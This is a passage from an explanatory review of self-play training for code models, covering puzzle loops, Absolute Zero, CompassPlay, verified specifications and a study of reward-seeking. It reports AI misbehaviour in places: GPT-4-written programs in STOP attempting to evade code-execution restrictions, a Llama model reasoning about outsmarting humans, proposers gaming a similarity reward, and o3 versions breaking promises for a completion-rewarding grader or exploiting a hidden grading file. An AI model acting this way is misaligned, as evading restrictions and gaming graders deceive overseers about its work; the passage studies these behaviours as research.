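Most of the improvement came from the first 25,000 pairs. The next million added little, and Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds. Their experiments don't show why the later pairs helped so little, but the design suggests a few possible reasons. The model may have been mainly learning the format, which would take only a small dataset. The second round's prompts also drew on the same 155 puzzles as the first round's. And because the model trains on the puzzles as well as the solutions, fine-tuning probably makes it more likely to write puzzles of the kind it can already solve.

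Self-play in chess or Go doesn't have this last problem, because the opponent improves along with the player, whereas nothing in the 2022 loop rewards the model for writing harder puzzles.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a similar slowdown with a newer 4-billion-parameter model. The model had to infer a text-processing program from two examples, and an exact interpreter checked the results on further examples. Across four training runs, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

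Strozzi also compared the original and trained models with more attempts per task. On the easier tasks, the trained model led with 8 attempts, 53.0% to 46.0%, but the original led with 64, 68.0% to 61.5%. The original overtook the trained model in all four runs. Training had made rare successes more common but narrowed the range of tasks the model could solve. Haluptzok and colleagues found no such reversal with up to 100 attempts, at which point their trained model was still far ahead. However, their model, GPT-Neo, started from a much lower level, and a reversal could still occur with more attempts.

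In other loops, models have kept improving for longer. In *UCoder* (2025), repeated training on self-generated coding problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.1 to 13.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 3.0 to 4.9. The scores then fluctuated slightly, and *UCoder* recommends stopping early.

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write short Lua programs and predict what each would print. A program entered the training set only if at least one of four predictions was wrong. Accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% over three rounds, so nearly all of the gain came after the first round. But the training set also grew, from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. A single round of training on 2,100 programs from the original model reached 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference was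 too small to show that repeating the loop had helped.

Schröder's task has an advantage over puzzles because running a Lua program produces the right answer even when the model never predicts it. A puzzle's verifier only checks whether a given answer is right, so the model has nothing to train on from a puzzle it never solves.

### Small models, puzzles only

Haluptzok and colleagues trained only small models and tested them only on puzzles. They left open how much a model as large as Codex would gain. They also expect that training exclusively on puzzles would damage a model's understanding of English, which matters because most people describe programs in English. Most subjects outside programming have no verifier that gives a definite answer, so using the loop there would mean filtering its data in some less reliable way.

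Kalai later worked on a form of self-improvement that needs no access to a model's weights. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) begins with a short program called the improver. It sends GPT-4 some code and a description of how that code will be scored, collects several suggested improvements and returns the best. The improver then runs on its own source code. Each new version is scored on how well it improves solutions to another task, a small case of the parity-with-noise problem from P3. GPT-4 came up with known search strategies, such as keeping several good candidates at once, and the average score rose over three rounds. One improved version also did better than the original on five tasks it had not been optimized for. On one of them, a form of SAT, the score rose from 21% to 75%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell.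 A small fraction of the programs GPT-4 wrote included attempts to get around the restrictions on running code. Zelikman and colleagues do not call the method full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changes. All of the gain is in the Python program around it, which a person can read.

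## Choosing better problems and trusting the check

The 2022 loop did not reward the model for writing harder or more useful puzzles, so easy ones filled its training data. Several later systems reward the proposer for its problems as well as the solver for its answers. These systems depend even more on the check, because its results now shape the problems too.

### A reward for difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train one model in both roles by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each task involves a short Python program p, an input i and the output o that p returns for i. In deduction, the solver gets p and i and predicts o. In abduction, it gets p and o and can answer with any input that produces o. In induction, it gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs,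 and writes a program that must also reproduce the other half.

Abduction closely resembles a programming puzzle with `p(y) == o` as the verifier. A puzzle may have no answer, but every abduction task has at least one, because the Absolute Zero proposer has to supply an input from which the interpreter computes `o`. The proposer can still pose hard tasks. For example, a program can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from their product means solving the factoring problem.

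The model started with only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt for a deduction or abduction task showed some of the model's own past tasks and asked for a different one. The interpreter ran every program twice and discarded those whose output changed between runs.

To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts each task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

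$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts has a success rate of s = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. A task that the solver always or never gets right has a reward of 0.

The highest possible reward with eight attempts is 0.875, for a task solved exactly once, but one success fewer brings the reward down to zero. Aiming for the hardest solvable tasks is therefore a poor strategy. Suppose the solver's true chance of success is c and it makes n attempts. The average of 1 − s is 1 − c, but the proposer forfeits a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − c)^n. The expected reward is

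$$(1 - c) - (1 - c)^n$$

For n = 8, this peaks at about 0.65, when c is roughly 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a c of about 6%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the problems get.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Training raised the coding version's average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training tasks were about code. The mean of the two averages, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. The gain in this mean grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

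Training the proposer contributed little of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the model for new tasks, the average score of their general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Leaving past tasks out of the prompt lowered the average more, by 3.0 points, perhaps because the new tasks became less varied.

They also report what they call an "uh-oh moment", in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages from this model and conclude that self-play of this kind still needs oversight. A strange sentence is weak evidence of what a model would do, but it does illustrate how little the interpreter checks. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, so the reasoning in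 between could contain anything.

### A reward for usefulness

Two tasks with the same success rate can teach a solver different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the Absolute Zero loop but rewards a task for the direction in which it would move the solver's weights. The calculation uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the model's error on an example fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient for 32 mathematics problems with reference solutions. If θ stands for the weights and L_ref for the error on those 32 problems, a small training step of size η on the proposed task reduces that error by about

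$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta \, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The inner product on the right also grows with the length of g, so a proposer could raise it without improving g's direction. CompassPlay therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Tasks that the solver always or never solves still earn none of this reward.

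Over three runs of each method, CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is less certain, since CompassPlay's runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Computing gradients also lengthened a full run to 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for Absolute Zero. After 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Unlike Absolute Zero, CompassPlay also had human help, from the 32 mathematics problems and their solutions.

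One run in the same experiments trained only the solver. Compared with that run, the difficulty reward raised the coding score by 1.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.3, which fits the small effect that Zhao and colleagues had found.

In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for the proof checker Lean. Each prompt included a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem supplied the reference gradient. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of the one in the prompt, and many differed only in their names. Lean correctly accepted the proofs. The copying came from the proposer's reward, which favored similarity. After the team multiplied the reward by a measure of novelty, copying fell below 0.5%, and the method reached the difficulty reward's final count of proved theorems with 40% fewer GPU-hours,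 though each was run only once.

Other methods steer the proposer through its prompt. In ACES, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) had a language model label puzzles by the programming skills they require, then asked for new puzzles with chosen combinations of skills, to cover many combinations. In GASP, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) used hard "goalpost" problems to guide what the proposer writes.

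### Models that set puzzles for each other

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) tested how well current models write puzzles by having 18 models challenge each other in 918 duels. A duel lasts 14 rounds, and the two models take turns as proposer. The proposer writes a programming puzzle and its own solution. If that solution fails, the opponent scores. If it passes, the opponent tries the puzzle without seeing the solution. A correct answer makes the round a draw, and a wrong one gives the proposer the point.

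GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 38.2% of its rounds as proposer. GPT-5.4 was the best proposer by far, winning 60.4%. Across all models, about one proposal in six won its round. Opponents solved 55.6% of the proposed puzzles, and another 28.2% failed because the proposer's own solution was wrong.

Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is much harder than solving them. The gap between 97.6% and 38.2% exaggerates the difference, because a proposer can win only when its opponent fails. Adding stronger solvers to the tournament would lower every proposer's score even if the puzzles stayed the same. The 28.2% figure is better evidence, because those proposers failed on problems they wrote themselves. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash was 51.2%. Typical causes were arithmetic mistakes and wrong assumptions about how Python behaves.

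Puzzles that win duels are not necessarily good practice. Half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse. A proposer can choose a secret, scramble it and ask the solver to recover it, much like the example with the two primes. Such a puzzle may be very hard, but a solver may learn little from it about other problems.

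The tournament cost about $2,400 and needed no human puzzle writers. Its ranking correlates with those of established benchmarks (0.84 with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning). Because the puzzles are new, leaked answers are less of a problem than they are for P3, but some solvers still won by recognizing things they had memorized.

### Kalai and Haluptzok's alignment argument

In their May 2023 post for Microsoft Research, Kalai and Haluptzok argue that puzzles have an advantage for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Puzzles are standalone problems that can be "perfectly verified for meeting a precise objective". Many goals for AI are ambiguous, and an imprecise objective can have unintended consequences. They give the example of a mathematics tutoring app, designed by an AI, that turns out to be addictive.

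They present this as the good side of a limitation, which is that a solution may work only for the one input the puzzle checks. The search solvers' fixed answer [2022, 1] to the puzzle about crossing lines is an example. Schuster and colleagues also note in passing that a solution to the puzzle asking for a million-character string could spell out the whole string in its code, which "may not pass a human code review".

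Both solutions are correct because they meet the puzzle's requirements. The mistake is to treat the solution as a general program. Running it on other inputs would reveal the fixed answer, but tests never cover every input.

A second difficulty is that a model that writes its own verifiers produces many objectives that are precise but not what anyone meant. When Haluptzok and colleagues inspected some of the synthetic puzzles by hand, they found unused inputs, misused concepts and puzzles that did not test what they appeared to test. One puzzle asks for a list of triangles, each given by the lengths of its sides. The code requires the three lengths to add up to 5, but the variable that holds this perimeter is named `side`. An error message reads "Invalid triangle", yet the code never checks that the lengths can form one. The solution printed with the puzzle gives side lengths of 5, 0 and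 0, and the verifier accepts it.

This pair may do little harm as training data. It correctly shows that a program makes a function return True, and reading code for what it does rather than what its names suggest is a useful skill. But the example limits the alignment argument. The ambiguity in the tutoring app arises when someone turns a wish into an objective. A puzzle avoids this only because its verifier has already been written, and whoever wrote it could have made the same kind of mistake.

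### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification deals with the first difficulty. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) run self-play on specifications instead of puzzles. A specification defines which inputs a function must handle and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a Rust program with proof hints, and a tool called Verus tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

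Their example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires that the list have at least one element, that no element exceed the result, and that some element equal the result. Verus would reject a program that always returns 7, but a puzzle with the same purpose would supply one list, say [3, 7, 2], and accept that program.

Verus can also reject a correct program when it fails to find a proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore don't penalize failures, and fine-tune the solver only on programs that pass. They don't update the proposer's weights. Instead, they prompt it with earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate, and ask for a new one at a chosen level. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver passed 55% of attempts on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant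 to be hard.

The solver was a Qwen2.5 coding model with 3 billion parameters, and the loop started from 274 specifications. These are the pass@1 scores on two sets of problems that the team held out:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompting method (AlphaVerus) | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the original specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play with new specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |
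| Self-play without checking the solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the check, the scores fell by more than half. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average over all measures by a relative 5.6%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by 10.6%. As in Absolute Zero, variety mattered more than targeting a level of difficulty.

Repeating the loop also helped more than it had in 2022. Pass@1 on the original problems reached 21.0% when the proposer wrote 1,000 new specifications in one round, and 42.3% when it wrote the same number over five rounds. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since each round includes another try at every earlier problem.

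The second difficulty remains, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for finding the largest number in a list left out the requirement that the result be in the list. A program that always returned the largest integer Rust can store in that type would then be provably correct for every list, even though it would be useless. Wilf and colleagues screen new specifications by running Verus on an empty placeholder function and having it assume the function is correct. This removes malformed specifications, slightly more than half of the total, but it can't detect well-formed ones that state the wrong requirements.

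### What a model learns to pursue

Even a perfect check of a perfect specification tests only the output. A model might produce correct answers because it has learned to do the task, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that these two cases look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

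Their study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 on tasks about coding style and honesty rather than on programming puzzles. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To measure reward-seeking, the team fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

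A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to choose what the grader favored more often on coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between other parties, with no grader involved.

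These results come from one training run, so they don't show what caused the increase or whether exact checks would have prevented it. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to think exact checks would help. When a grader's judgment differs from what the developers want, training pushes the model directly away from their intent. In a separate test, they found that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, became more sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests, with the average shift in its behaviour rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. A verifier that cannot be fooled removes the reward for cheating, so Kalai and Haluptzok's argument holds to that extent.

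A model that thinks about the grader and correctly predicts what it will accept still gets full marks, so training has no way to correct the habit. Puzzles could encourage it, because the solver's job is to read the source code of the check and satisfy it. In other settings the same behaviour is a fault. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a version of o3 found a hidden grading file and added an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it. It is not known whether practice on puzzles makes this more likely, but their method could test this by comparing a model's sensitivity to the grader before and after self-play.
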